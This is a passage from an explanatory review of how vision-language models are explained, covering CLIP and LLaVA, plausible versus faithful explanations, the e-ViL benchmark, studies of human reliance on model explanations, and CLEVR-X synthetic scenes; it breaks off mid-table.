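# Explaining vision-language models: written justifications, attention maps, internal interventions and in-context impersonation

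## What it means to explain a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text together and outputs either new text or a score for how well the two match. People use VLMs to search photo collections, label pictures and answer questions about them, sometimes for someone who cannot see the picture. The model computes its output using millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can read the reasons for an answer directly from them. Researchers must find other evidence of those reasons, and they disagree about what evidence would be sufficient. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025) list the lack of a unified definition of a valid explanation among the field's basic problems in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, a systematic review of 55 publications.

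### Models that match and models that write

VLMs come in two main designs. One is the contrastive model, which learns to tell matching image-text pairs from mismatched ones. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two separate networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into an embedding, a list of numbers of fixed length. Training used batches of 32,768 pairs and adjusted the encoders to bring each image's embedding close to that of its own text and push it away from those of the other 32,767 texts in the batch.

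"Close" here means a high cosine similarity. For an image embedding u and a text embedding v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes for which it has had no labelled training examples. This is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one caption per class, usually from the template "A photo of a {label}." CLIP embeds the captions and the image, then picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a scale factor learned in training, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100, and applies a softmax. The softmax raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their sum. Suppose the photo shows a man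 on a surfboard, the scale factor is 100 and the similarities (invented here) are as follows.

| Caption | Cosine similarity | Scaled score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a surfer. | 0.28 | 28 | 95.2% |
| A photo of a swimmer. | 0.25 | 25 | 4.7% |
| A photo of a sailor. | 0.20 | 20 | 0.03% |

The scale factor turns a gap of 0.03 in similarity into a gap of 90 points in probability. Without it, the same similarities would give 34.6%, 33.5% and 31.9%. The probabilities also depend on which captions the user offers. Even a photo of a cat would get three probabilities that add up to 100%, so the answer to "why surfer?" depends partly on the other captions in the list.

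With this method, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 object classes, without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labelled training images. Accuracy also depends on how the labels are worded. The label "crane" alone could mean a bird or a construction machine, and ImageNet contains both. Putting labels into the photo template raised accuracy by 1.3%. Radford and colleagues found zero-shot CLIP quite weak at some tasks that people find easy, such as counting objects in synthetic scenes.

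CLIP outputs a score and no words, so any explanation of the score has to come from a separate method. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) compared seven such methods on artworks and found that they capture some aspects of how people interpret the same images.

A generative model writes its answer. At its core is a language model, which produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each predicted from the tokens before it. The designer's problem is to get a picture into that sequence. LLaVA, the Large Language and Vision Assistant, has a simple solution. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, took CLIP's image encoder, which turns an image X into a grid of features Z, and multiplied those features by a learned matrix W:

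H = W · Z.

The rows of H have the same length as the language model's word embeddings, so the model can process them as extra tokens alongside the question. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the image, the question and everything the model has already written. If the model gives its answer before its reasons, the answer is part of the input it uses to write those reasons.

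LLaVA's training data show that a system can produce fluent, sensible reasoning about a photo it never received. Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 images with captions. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and step-by-step reasoning about images, 77,000 of them reasoning examples. Language models without access to the images had written these 158,000 examples from human captions and lists of objects with their coordinates, under instructions to answer as if they could see the picture.

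Current models keep much of this plan. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Encoders related to CLIP remain the favourites, and versions of one of them, SigLIP2, lead the ranking in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (2026) contrasts the LLaVA plan, in which a small connector joins image features to an existing language model, with native multimodal models, which learn image and word representations in one shared framework. Some recent models have no image encoder and feed patches straight into the language model; *NeoMME* (2026) names Fuyu and SOLO among them.

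### Attention and visual question answering

Most of these networks are transformers, and the central operation of a transformer is attention. For each token the network computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens available to it, turns the comparison scores into weights with a softmax, and builds the token's new representation as the weighted sum of the values:

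attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of the key vectors. While the model is producing the word "surfing", for example, one attention step might put a weight of 0.6 on a patch with the surfboard, 0.3 on a patch of wave and 0.1 on everything else. The weights are positive, they add up to 1, and anyone with access to the model can print them out. That makes them tempting as an explanation, and Kibria and colleagues found attention-based techniques to be the commonest kind in the studies they reviewed. But a transformer performs this step many times over in dozens of layers, and a good share of the information travels around the attention step through so-called skip connections.

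Much of the research on explanation uses visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a question about an image, asked in ordinary language. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) proposed the free-form, open-ended version of the task in *VQA* and published a dataset of about 250,000 images, 760,000 questions and 10 million answers. Most answers are a few words long, so a program can mark them, but the mark doesn't show how the model arrived at its answer.

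### What can serve as an explanation

The most familiar candidate for an explanation is a written one, a sentence or passage in which a model gives reasons for its answer. In *Multimodal Explanations*, Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) collected 41,817 such explanations from people, averaging under nine words, for questions from the VQA dataset. They left out questions like "What is the color of the banana?" because people struggle to justify a colour. They then trained a model to produce similar sentences. One part of the model predicts the answer, and another takes the image, the question and that answer and writes a justification. The justification therefore comes after the decision and has no influence on it. To discourage the model from memorising which reasons go with which type of question, they included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers.

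Researchers often grade such sentences by their overlap with sentences that people wrote. BLEU counts how many of the generated word sequences, usually up to four words long, also occur in the human references. METEOR matches single words, including word stems and synonyms, and lowers the score when their order differs. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives more weight to those rare across the whole dataset, so "riding a wave" counts for more than "in the picture". None of the three uses information about the model's internal workings. The scores also do not always match human preference, so Park and colleagues added human judges.

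An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. Park and colleagues' model produced one with each sentence, an attention map of 14 by 14 cells, which they compared with regions that people had outlined as evidence for the answer. A map of the image alone is incomplete when the task also includes a question, since the same patch of wave matters for "what is he doing?" but hardly matters for "what colour is his hair?" Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that methods that explain one kind of input at a time systematically misrepresent models whose decisions depend on how image and text interact.

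Other researchers try to explain the model's internal mechanism. They study which components carry which information and how interventions, or changes to the model's internal activity, affect the output. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) is an example. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that individual features will correspond to things a person can name. "Steering" means strengthening or weakening these features.

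Another way to explain a model is to look for patterns in its behaviour across controlled prompts. The experimenter changes one element of the input, holds the rest fixed and records how the output changes. This method needs no access to the weights. For many commercial systems, the only other option is to use the model's own explanations.

### Plausible, faithful and grounded

*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) illustrates written explanations with a picture for which the answer is "surfing" and the reason is that the man is riding a wave on a surfboard. If a model gave that answer and reason, its explanation could be good in three separate ways.

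A written explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, grounded if the image supports it, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Suppose a model is asked which sport a photo shows, answers "surfing", and explains that the man is riding a wave. The explanation is surely plausible, and anyone can check whether it is grounded by looking for a man on a wave. The reader's judgment and the photo are not much help in deciding whether it is faithful. The model may have used the wave, or it may have answered "surfing" because the question asked about a sport and the picture contained a lot of blue water. In the second case, it then wrote the sentence that usually accompanies the word "surfing", which a person could have guessed from the answer without seeing the photo.

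An explanation can also be plausible or faithful without being grounded. If the man is standing on the beach with his board under his arm, "he is riding a wave" is still plausible to someone who has only the text, but it is no longer grounded. If a model mistakes a snowdrift for a wave, answers "surfing" to a picture of a snowboarder and gives the wave as its reason, the explanation may still be faithful, because that mistake produced the answer.

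Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) gave the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations its usual form in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language models. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Human ratings measure plausibility, because a rater who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Correct reference answers do not help either, because they reflect what the model should have done. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. However, a convincing but unfaithful reason for a prediction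 that a defendant will reoffend may leave a judge worse off than no reason at all.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) applies the distinction to written explanations in vision-language tasks and points out that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. A test of faithfulness therefore has to involve the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that the test be able to refute the explanation, and treats a causal explanation as a set of claims about what would happen if the thing it names were different. On this view, if a model explains its answer with "He is riding a wave", the answer should tend to change when someone edits the wave out of the photo.

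Even this test is not conclusive. If the answer stays "surfing", the wave may still have contributed, because the surfboard may have been enough on its own. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests which erase the supposedly important parts of an input assume that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. It seems especially doubtful in VQA, where the question determines which part of the image matters. They also expect that any explanation simple enough to read will lose information about the model, and that a determined critic will therefore always be able to find a case where it fails. They conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that researchers should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to rely on for a given model and kind of input.

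### In-context impersonation

Several studies that apply these ideas to VLMs are connected with the University of Tübingen: e-ViL (human ratings of written explanations), CLEVR-X (synthetic scenes), ZS-A2T (turning attention into sentences), and a paper on personas. EML Munich's publication page lists Leonard Salewski, a doctoral researcher supervised by Zeynep Akata and Hendrik Lensch, as an author of all four.

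Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, put the phrase "If you were a {persona}" into a prompt, with a persona such as a 4-year-old or a bird expert. They measured how well the language model did at a gambling game, at exam questions and at describing birds and cars for CLIP to recognise, but did not ask it for an explanation. They define in-context impersonation as making a model take on a persona through the prompt, without further training. The model samples its output t from p(t | c⁽ᵖ⁾), where c⁽ᵖ⁾ is the task description with persona p written into it.

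This is useful evidence because the weights and the task stay the same between runs, so a reliable difference between the outputs of the "4-year-old" and the "20-year-old" must come from the persona words. The difference has to be reliable because the model samples its text at random and small changes of wording can shift its behaviour. Salewski and colleagues therefore repeated their image-classification runs five times, and ran one of their two language models, Vicuna-13B, with six phrasings of the impersonation prompt.

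A difference of this kind shows what the persona words control, but not how. A prompt that mentions a bird expert might improve a description of a bird by drawing on specialist knowledge, or only by making the vocabulary of field guides more likely. In-context impersonation probes the model's behaviour, and the experimenter draws the conclusions. The model doesn't output reasons, so there is no explanation to judge for plausibility or test for faithfulness.

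## How people judge written explanations

Most researchers who study written explanations have asked people to judge them. Usually, a reader sees the image, the question, the model's answer and its reason, then rates how well the reason supports the answer. In a smaller group of experiments, people make a decision with advice from a model, and researchers compare their decisions with and without an explanation.

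### Models trained on human reasons

Park and colleagues collected human-written reasons in a dataset called VQA-X, which covers 28,180 images, and used it to train a model called PJ-X (Pointing and Justification). To find questions worth explaining, they looked for ones that, according to existing estimates, a person must be at least nine years old to answer.

PJ-X computes two attention maps over the image. It uses the first to choose among 3,000 possible answers and the second, which also depends on the chosen answer, to write the reason. Because the maps are separate, PJ-X can base its answer on one part of the image and its justification on another. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), the first version of this work, already reported this and also acknowledges that the text may not directly reflect the model's decision process.

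For 1,000 questions that PJ-X had answered correctly, three people compared its reason with a human-written one, without knowing which was which. They judged the model's reason as good or better in 45.1% of cases. The figure was 34.5% for a version that Park and colleagues trained on ordinary image descriptions, so readers apparently wanted evidence relevant to the question. PJ-X could also generate justifications for wrong answers. In one example, it wrongly labelled an activity "vacuuming", pointed to an object that looked a bit like a vacuum cleaner and wrote a reason that supported the label.

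In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning*, Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) left out the answering stage. They gave GPT-2, a text-only language model, the question and the correct answer, and trained it to write the reason. Their system, RVT (Rationale-VT Transformer), adds information about the picture in one of several forms. The simplest is a list of the names of objects that a separate program detected, such as "food" and "table".

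Researchers also tested GPT-2 with no information about the picture. Crowd workers who could see the image judged that its reasons supported the answer about half the time: 53.1% on questions about film scenes, 46.8% on a task comparing sentences with photos and 47.2% on a VQA dataset. The best form of visual information raised these figures to 60.9%, 47.5% and 63.3%. A question and its correct answer evidently contain much of the information needed to write an acceptable reason.

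### The e-ViL benchmark

By 2021 several vision-language models could explain their answers in writing, but their developers had used different datasets and asked raters different questions, so nobody could compare the results. *e-ViL* (Kayser, Camburu and colleagues, 2021) tested four models under the same rules on three datasets. Two of the datasets, VQA-X and VCR (Visual Commonsense Reasoning), already existed. VCR, introduced in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), asks about people's actions, roles and states of mind in film scenes. It requires a reason for every answer, on the principle that a system should be right "for the right reasons".

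The third dataset, e-SNLI-VE, was new, and building it showed how hard it is to collect reliable human explanations in bulk. It is based on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. Each pair is labelled by whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The premises in SNLI are photo captions. A later dataset, SNLI-VE, replaced each caption with its photo and kept the label.

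That caused errors wherever the photo showed details that the caption left out. The caption "A man and woman getting married" doesn't specify whether the couple are inside a church, so the label was "neutral". Another caption of the same photo mentions an open-air wedding, which rules the church out. In a sample that Kayser, Camburu and colleagues checked by hand, 38.6% of the neutral labels were wrong.

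Paid crowd workers relabelled the neutral pairs in the validation and test sets, which changed 39% of those labels. The much larger training set was filtered automatically, using a language model to compare each hypothesis with all five captions of the photo. The filter removed a "neutral" pair if the captions together pointed strongly to entailment or contradiction. This cut the error rate among neutral labels from 39% to 24% in a hand-checked sample, but only to 30% on the relabelled validation set. Many of the neutral labels used for training are therefore still wrong.

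The explanations came from e-SNLI, in which people had justified the labels of the original sentence pairs. Many explanations refer to the wording of a caption that a VLM never receives. After the merger, 36% of the explanations were incorrect for the photo, and another 22% were correct but clearly not the best available. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues removed explanations that contained phrases such as "synonym" or "rephrasing", pairs in which caption and hypothesis were almost identical, and pairs for which the five captions gave conflicting results. More than 430,000 pairs remained. Raters at least weakly accepted 82.8% of the remaining human explanations, compared with 91.4% for VQA-X and 87.9% for VCR. The task is also ambiguous. When three of the researchers labelled 100 pairs, all three agreed on only 54.

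Kayser, Camburu and colleagues also built a model, e-UG, which joins two existing networks, UNITER and GPT-2. UNITER, a VLM, encodes the words of the question together with regions of the image, so that each embedding also carries information about the other words and regions, and then predicts the answer. e-UG places UNITER's embeddings in front of the text of the question and answer, and GPT-2 continues the sequence with an explanation. As in PJ-X, the model predicts the answer before it generates the explanation.

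Raters first answered the question themselves, and the researchers threw out the ratings of anyone who got it wrong. Raters were then asked, "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?" A "yes" counted as 1, a "weak yes" as 2/3, a "weak no" as 1/3 and a "no" as 0. Three people rated each explanation. They also rated the human-written explanation for the same item, without knowing which one a model had written. Raters judged 300 explanations from each model on each dataset.

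The benchmark has three scores:

- S_T, the task score, measures how often the model answers correctly.
- S_E, the explanation score, is the average rating of its explanations, counting only questions that it answered correctly.
- S_O, the overall score, is the product of the two: S_O = S_T × S_E.

On VQA-X, e-UG had a task score of 80.5% and an explanation score of 71.5%, so

S_O = 0.805 × 0.715 = 0.576, or 57.6%.

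The multiplication in effect gives every explanation of a wrong answer a zero. This stops a model from scoring well with a few good explanations and many wrong answers. But it also treats explanations of wrong answers as worthless, which Kayser, Camburu and colleagues call a simplification. An explanation that faithfully reports a mistake, such as the snowdrift taken for a wave, could be very useful to whoever has to fix the model, but it would score zero.

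The explanation scores were as follows. FME is another model from before the benchmark.

| | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR | Mean S_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 65.4 | 59.6 | 52.7 | 59.2 |
| FME | 63.2 | 58.5 | 58.5 | 60.1 |
| RVT | 67.1 | 59.4 | 61.8 | 62.8 |
| e-UG | 71.5 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Human-written | 84.5 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

Even the human-written explanations scored well below 100, because the datasets were noisy and the raters were strict. The models were not rated on exactly the same questions, because each answered a different set correctly.

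Raters could also tick what was wrong with an explanation. The most common complaint, ticked for 23% to 26% of each model's explanations, was that the explanation did not sufficiently justify the answer. An example is "because it's cloudy" as the reason for saying that the sea is not calm. Raters also marked 25.0% of explanations from PJ-X, 21.8% from FME, 20.4% from RVT and 15.9% from e-UG as untrue to the image. They marked between 7% and 14% as making no sense, such as "a woman is a woman".

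### Good ratings with little use of the image

RVT had the second-highest mean score, although the version in the benchmark received only a list of object labels. PJ-X and FME, which received features computed from the whole image, scored lower on average, though PJ-X beat RVT by 0.2 points on e-SNLI-VE. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues attribute RVT's result to GPT-2, which can learn to write convincing explanations without relying much on the picture. RVT was the worst of the four at answering the VQA-X questions, with a task score of 68.6, but its explanations there ranked second.

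RVT also has a stronger language model than PJ-X and FME, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the image. Comparing RVT with e-UG is better, since both use GPT-2 to write explanations. e-UG has richer visual input, and its mean score was 5.7 points higher, with fewer complaints that explanations were untrue to the image. Complaints about insufficient justification hardly changed, at 24.2% for RVT and 25.0% for e-UG. Access to the image seems to have helped the model avoid false statements more than it helped it justify its answers.

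Some of the datasets make it easy to write a plausible explanation without using the picture. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues point out that many VQA-X explanations are trivial, such as giving the wave and surfboard as a reason for "surfing". A rater who looks at the photo will usually see both and accept the reason. The rating therefore combines whether the sentence is plausible with whether it is grounded in the image, and the separate list of shortcomings is needed to tell them apart.

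### Automatic scores and later models

Rating thousands of explanations by hand is expensive, so developers often rely on automatic scores such as BLEU and METEOR. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues checked ten such scores against human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

BERTScore did best across the three datasets, but reached only 0.293. It compares the embeddings of words, so it counts similar meanings as well as identical words. METEOR came close with 0.288, and the four-word version of BLEU reached 0.216. The scores did better on VQA-X, where METEOR reached 0.438, and far worse on VCR, where the maximum was 0.138.

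An example in the same paper shows why. If the question is whether a girl is happy, her smile and a goal by her team can both be good reasons for "yes", but a sentence about one shares almost no words with a sentence about the other. The problem should grow with the number of acceptable reasons, and there are many for VCR's questions about motives and intentions. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues still had to use automatic scores to choose their own models' training settings, because repeating the human evaluation for each candidate would have cost too much.

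Model-written explanations soon caught up with human-written ones. *NLX-GPT* (2022) replaces the separate answering and explaining modules with a single network. The network writes the answer and the explanation as one text in the form "the answer is … because …", so the answer still comes before the reason.

In *Harnessing the Power of Multi-task Pre-training*, Plüster, Ambsdorf and colleagues (2022) used the same format. They created OFA-X by further training OFA, a general-purpose VLM that had already learned tasks such as captioning and object detection, on the e-ViL datasets. They followed the e-ViL rating procedure, with at least five raters per explanation, and also asked raters to choose directly between the model's explanation and the human one.

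| | Rating, human-written | Rating, OFA-X | Raters preferring human-written | Raters preferring OFA-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 89.9 | 89.5 | 31.1% | 43.9% |
| e-SNLI-VE | 85.0 | 85.7 | 34.0% | 41.1% |
| VCR | 87.6 | 68.9 | 53.4% | 26.4% |

These raters were more generous than the earlier ones, who gave the human-written VQA-X explanations only 84.5. It is therefore safer to compare each model with the human explanations in its own study. On VQA-X, e-UG was 13 points behind the human explanations, and OFA-X was 0.4 points behind. NLX-GPT, rated 83.2, came between the two models.

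The automatic scores did not reliably reflect the improvement in human ratings. On VQA-X, BERTScore rose only from 87.0 for e-UG to 87.2 for OFA-X. On VCR, the human rating rose from 65.1 to 68.9 while METEOR fell from 22.5 to 12.2, so a developer relying on METEOR would have rejected the model that people preferred.

On two of the three datasets, human ratings no longer distinguished a model's explanations from the human-written ones it had learned from. Plüster and colleagues called for harder datasets. They stressed that the ratings measure plausibility, or persuasiveness, and saw a growing ethical problem in releasing models whose explanations are persuasive but not known to be faithful.

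### Models as judges

Researchers now often prompt a VLM to act as a judge, rating or comparing outputs in place of a person, because it has access to the image, unlike BERTScore and similar metrics. Studies from 2026 have compared VLM judges with people, mostly on material other than explanations.

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) comes closest to testing a judge of explanations. It tested GPT-4o as a judge of what VLMs wrote about scientific figures. Human annotators and GPT-4o looked for errors in the same 120 texts. They agreed fairly well on wrong numbers and on mistakes about visual features such as colours, with an F1 score of 0.70 for both. F1 combines the share of real errors that the judge found with the share of the errors it flagged that were real. GPT-4o flagged omissions too often, and it caught only 7% of the content that people had marked as invented, because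 it accepted plausible fabrications as valid. This is a serious weakness in a judge of explanations, which needs to catch plausible details that aren't in the picture. GPT-4o is a model from 2024, and a newer judge may catch more.

A second difficulty is getting a judge to apply one criterion at a time. *VisionQ* (2026) asked VLM judges which of several computer-vision methods had produced the best output by a named criterion, and used the developers' published claims about their methods as the answer key. The strongest judge agreed with the key 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for chance. Most of that agreement remained when the question was only about overall preference. *VisionQ* therefore warns against treating a judge's score on a criterion as evidence about that criterion alone. If the same holds for explanations, a judge asked to rate whether a sentence is grounded may partly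 be rating how good it sounds.

Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can agree with each other while sharing a standard that people don't hold. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people and VLMs compare pairs of generated images and measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 among the VLMs and 0.30 among people. But the best VLM judge reached only 0.30 with the human majority, and the other two 0.12 to 0.14. Much of the gap came from ties. The human majority considered the two images about equal in 30 of 60 pairs, and the VLM majority in only 5.

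*ImagenWorld* (2026), which also covers generated images, reports more encouraging results. On broad qualities such as relevance to the prompt, a VLM's ratings correlated with people's at between 0.57 and 0.70, about as high as the correlation between one person and another. On visible defects such as unreadable text or misaligned layouts, the VLM was too lenient. These studies support using VLM judges for rough comparisons of overall quality, with people checking the details. Even a judge that matched human raters perfectly would, like them, be judging the text and the image without evidence of how the answer was produced.

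### Do explanations help people decide?

People who use a VLM often have to decide whether to believe its answers. An explanation helps if it makes them more likely to accept correct answers and reject incorrect ones. Unlike ratings, experiments on reliance measure both, so they can detect whether a convincing explanation leads people to accept a mistake.

Park and colleagues ran an early test of this kind. People saw an image, a question and the correct answer, with or without PJ-X's explanation, and guessed whether PJ-X had answered correctly, which it had in half the cases. Their guesses were right 57.5% of the time without an explanation and 70.0% with one. However, they were shown the correct answer, which an ordinary user doesn't have. If the correct answer is "yes" and the explanation supports "no", the model's mistake is obvious.

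Later results were less favourable. *The Illusion of Competence* (Sieker, Junker and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations made people rate VQA models as more competent even when, without the raters' knowledge, the models had received the images without colour.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays. For every image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestions were correct 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 X-rays with the suggestion alone, 20 with a heatmap of the image added, 20 with a written explanation added and 20 with both. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same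 network made all the suggestions. A VLM trained on radiology reports wrote each explanation after the finding had been chosen.

Three experienced radiologists had checked the suggestions and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation can contain correct information even when the suggestion is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease.

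On average, participants ranked the system that gave only written explanations first and the one that gave only a heatmap last, behind the system that gave no explanation. They also believed the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the one with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw only a written explanation were less accurate than people who saw a heatmap (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points). The worst case was a wrong suggestion with a relatively correct explanation, where text made people 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did. But when the suggestion was right and the explanation was poor, people with text alone did better than those with a heatmap or both, because they were more inclined to agree despite the poor explanation. Over all cases these effects cancelled out, and the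 four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy.

In the doctoral thesis *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, which covers both e-ViL and this experiment, Kayser (2025) concludes that clinicians strongly prefer language-based explanations but over-rely on them, which leads to more diagnostic errors. The extra errors occurred where the system's advice was wrong. In a hospital, the overall effect would depend on how often that happens and on how much worse it is to accept a false finding than to dismiss a true one.

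The combination of text and heatmap was the most useful when correct advice came with good explanations and incorrect advice came with poor ones. In those cases, accuracy was 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with the heatmap alone. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people combined visual and verbal cues to work out whether the AI was right. However, users can't know in advance whether they are facing such a case.

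Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar pattern with a newer model and members of the public. Their 240 participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each judged whether the asking price was reasonable in 16 listings with photos and technical specifications. GPT-5.1 gave advice, and the researchers chose the listings so that its advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants also received a written explanation. Independently of that, some saw the separate verdicts GPT-5.1 had reached from the photos alone and from the specifications alone.

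| Added to the advice | Followed correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanation | rose from 69.9% to 74.6% | fell from 40.0% to 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts | rose from 69.8% to 74.7% | fell from 41.9% to 35.8% |

Explanations improved decisions overall, since people followed correct advice more often and the small drop in rejections of wrong advice could easily be chance. The net gain can be worked out from the table. Correct advice made up three quarters of the cases and wrong advice one quarter, so the change in accuracy was

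0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 ≈ 2.9 points.

Mishra and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The data fit a simpler account, in which people who see an explanation agree with the AI more often, whether its advice is right or wrong. If agreement rises equally in both cases, decisions improve when the AI is right more than half the time and get worse when it is right less than half the time. The benefit then comes from the AI's accuracy, and a persuasive sentence with no content might help just as much. Someone who accepted every piece of advice would have scored 75%, while the four groups averaged between 61.8% and 66.9%.

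The separate verdicts were supposed to alert people to conflicts between photos and specifications. Participants mostly ignored these conflicts and took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation that the advice was right, even though the researchers had made the advice equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not.

The risk is greatest for people who cannot see the image at all, including blind users who ask a VLM about their surroundings. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, tried to protect them by showing a quality score next to each explanation. The score has two parts. Visual Fidelity measures whether the explanation is grounded. GPT-4o turns the explanation into a list of yes-or-no questions about the image and then answers them, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the chosen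 answer over the alternatives. Another model estimates how strongly the explanation, with the answer words masked, supports each option:

Contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all the options.

In one example, a VLM says that a photo was taken at noon, citing a clock on a building and shadows from a high sun. The right answer is "afternoon". Only half of the visual details are accurate, so Visual Fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98 but also "afternoon" at 0.72, with the other options close to zero, so Contrastiveness is 0.57. The explanation never gives the time on the clock, which would have decided the answer. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which clearly signals a problem even though the explanation reads well.

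He and colleagues then asked people to judge, without seeing the image, whether a VLM's answer was correct. On one set of everyday questions, adding the product of the two scores to the explanation raised accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which people believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. Either score alone cut that rate by only about 2 to 4 points. This fits the finding that accurate descriptions misled clinicians when the diagnosis was wrong, since checking that an explanation is grounded does not establish that it supports the right answer. He and colleagues have yet to test the scores extensively with blind users.

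Participants made better decisions because the scores were lower when the VLM was likely to be wrong. They could use the scores without learning anything about how the VLM had reached its answer. When He and colleagues relabeled the scores with a generic "AI confidence" but kept the numbers, people did about equally well. How closely a score tracked the VLM's actual accuracy accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how well people decided.

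## Synthetic scenes where the correct explanation is known

People who rate explanations of photos have to decide for themselves what counts as a good reason, and they often disagree. Some researchers avoid this problem by generating the pictures, questions and answers with a program. This gives them a full record of each scene and of the steps that lead to the answer, and they can derive a correct explanation from this record.

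### CLEVR and its programs

Much of this work builds on CLEVR, a dataset of 100,000 computer-generated pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with almost a million questions. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *CLEVR* to test whether VQA models reason about a picture or exploit regularities in the data. For example, a model might correctly answer "snow" when asked "What covers the ground?" only because people tend to ask that question about snowy pictures. The name alludes to Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching.

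Each picture begins as a scene graph, a record of three to ten objects and the spatial relations between them. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours, which allows 96 combinations. Graphics software renders the picture from the graph. Because the graph comes first, it has none of the omissions and mistakes that people make when they annotate photos.

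Each question comes with a functional program, a series of basic operations that a computer can run on the scene graph to get the answer. For "How many cyan objects are right of the purple metallic ball?" the program is

`count(filter_color(cyan, relate(right, unique(filter_shape(sphere, filter_material(metal, filter_color(purple, scene()))))))).`

The computer runs it from the inside out. It starts with every object in the scene, uses three filters to find the purple metal sphere, and checks that there is exactly one. It then finds everything to the right of that sphere, keeps the cyan objects and counts them.

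Johnson and colleagues discarded questions with ambiguous or unnecessary references. They also sampled questions so that the possible answers were about equally common within each family of similar questions. Some regularities remained, because a model given the question but not the picture still answered 42% of counting questions correctly, although the answers range from zero to ten.

### How CLEVR-X makes an explanation

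*CLEVR-X* (Salewski, Koepke and colleagues, 2022) turned these records into written explanations in three steps. For example, a simplified scene for the question about the purple ball has four objects. A small cyan rubber cylinder and a red cube are to the right of the ball, and a cyan cube is to its left.

The first step is to trace the program, recording which objects the filtering and relating operations return.

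| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Take all objects | ball, cylinder, red cube, cyan cube |
| Keep the purple metal sphere | ball |
| Find everything to its right | cylinder, red cube |
| Keep what is cyan | cylinder |
| Count | 1 |

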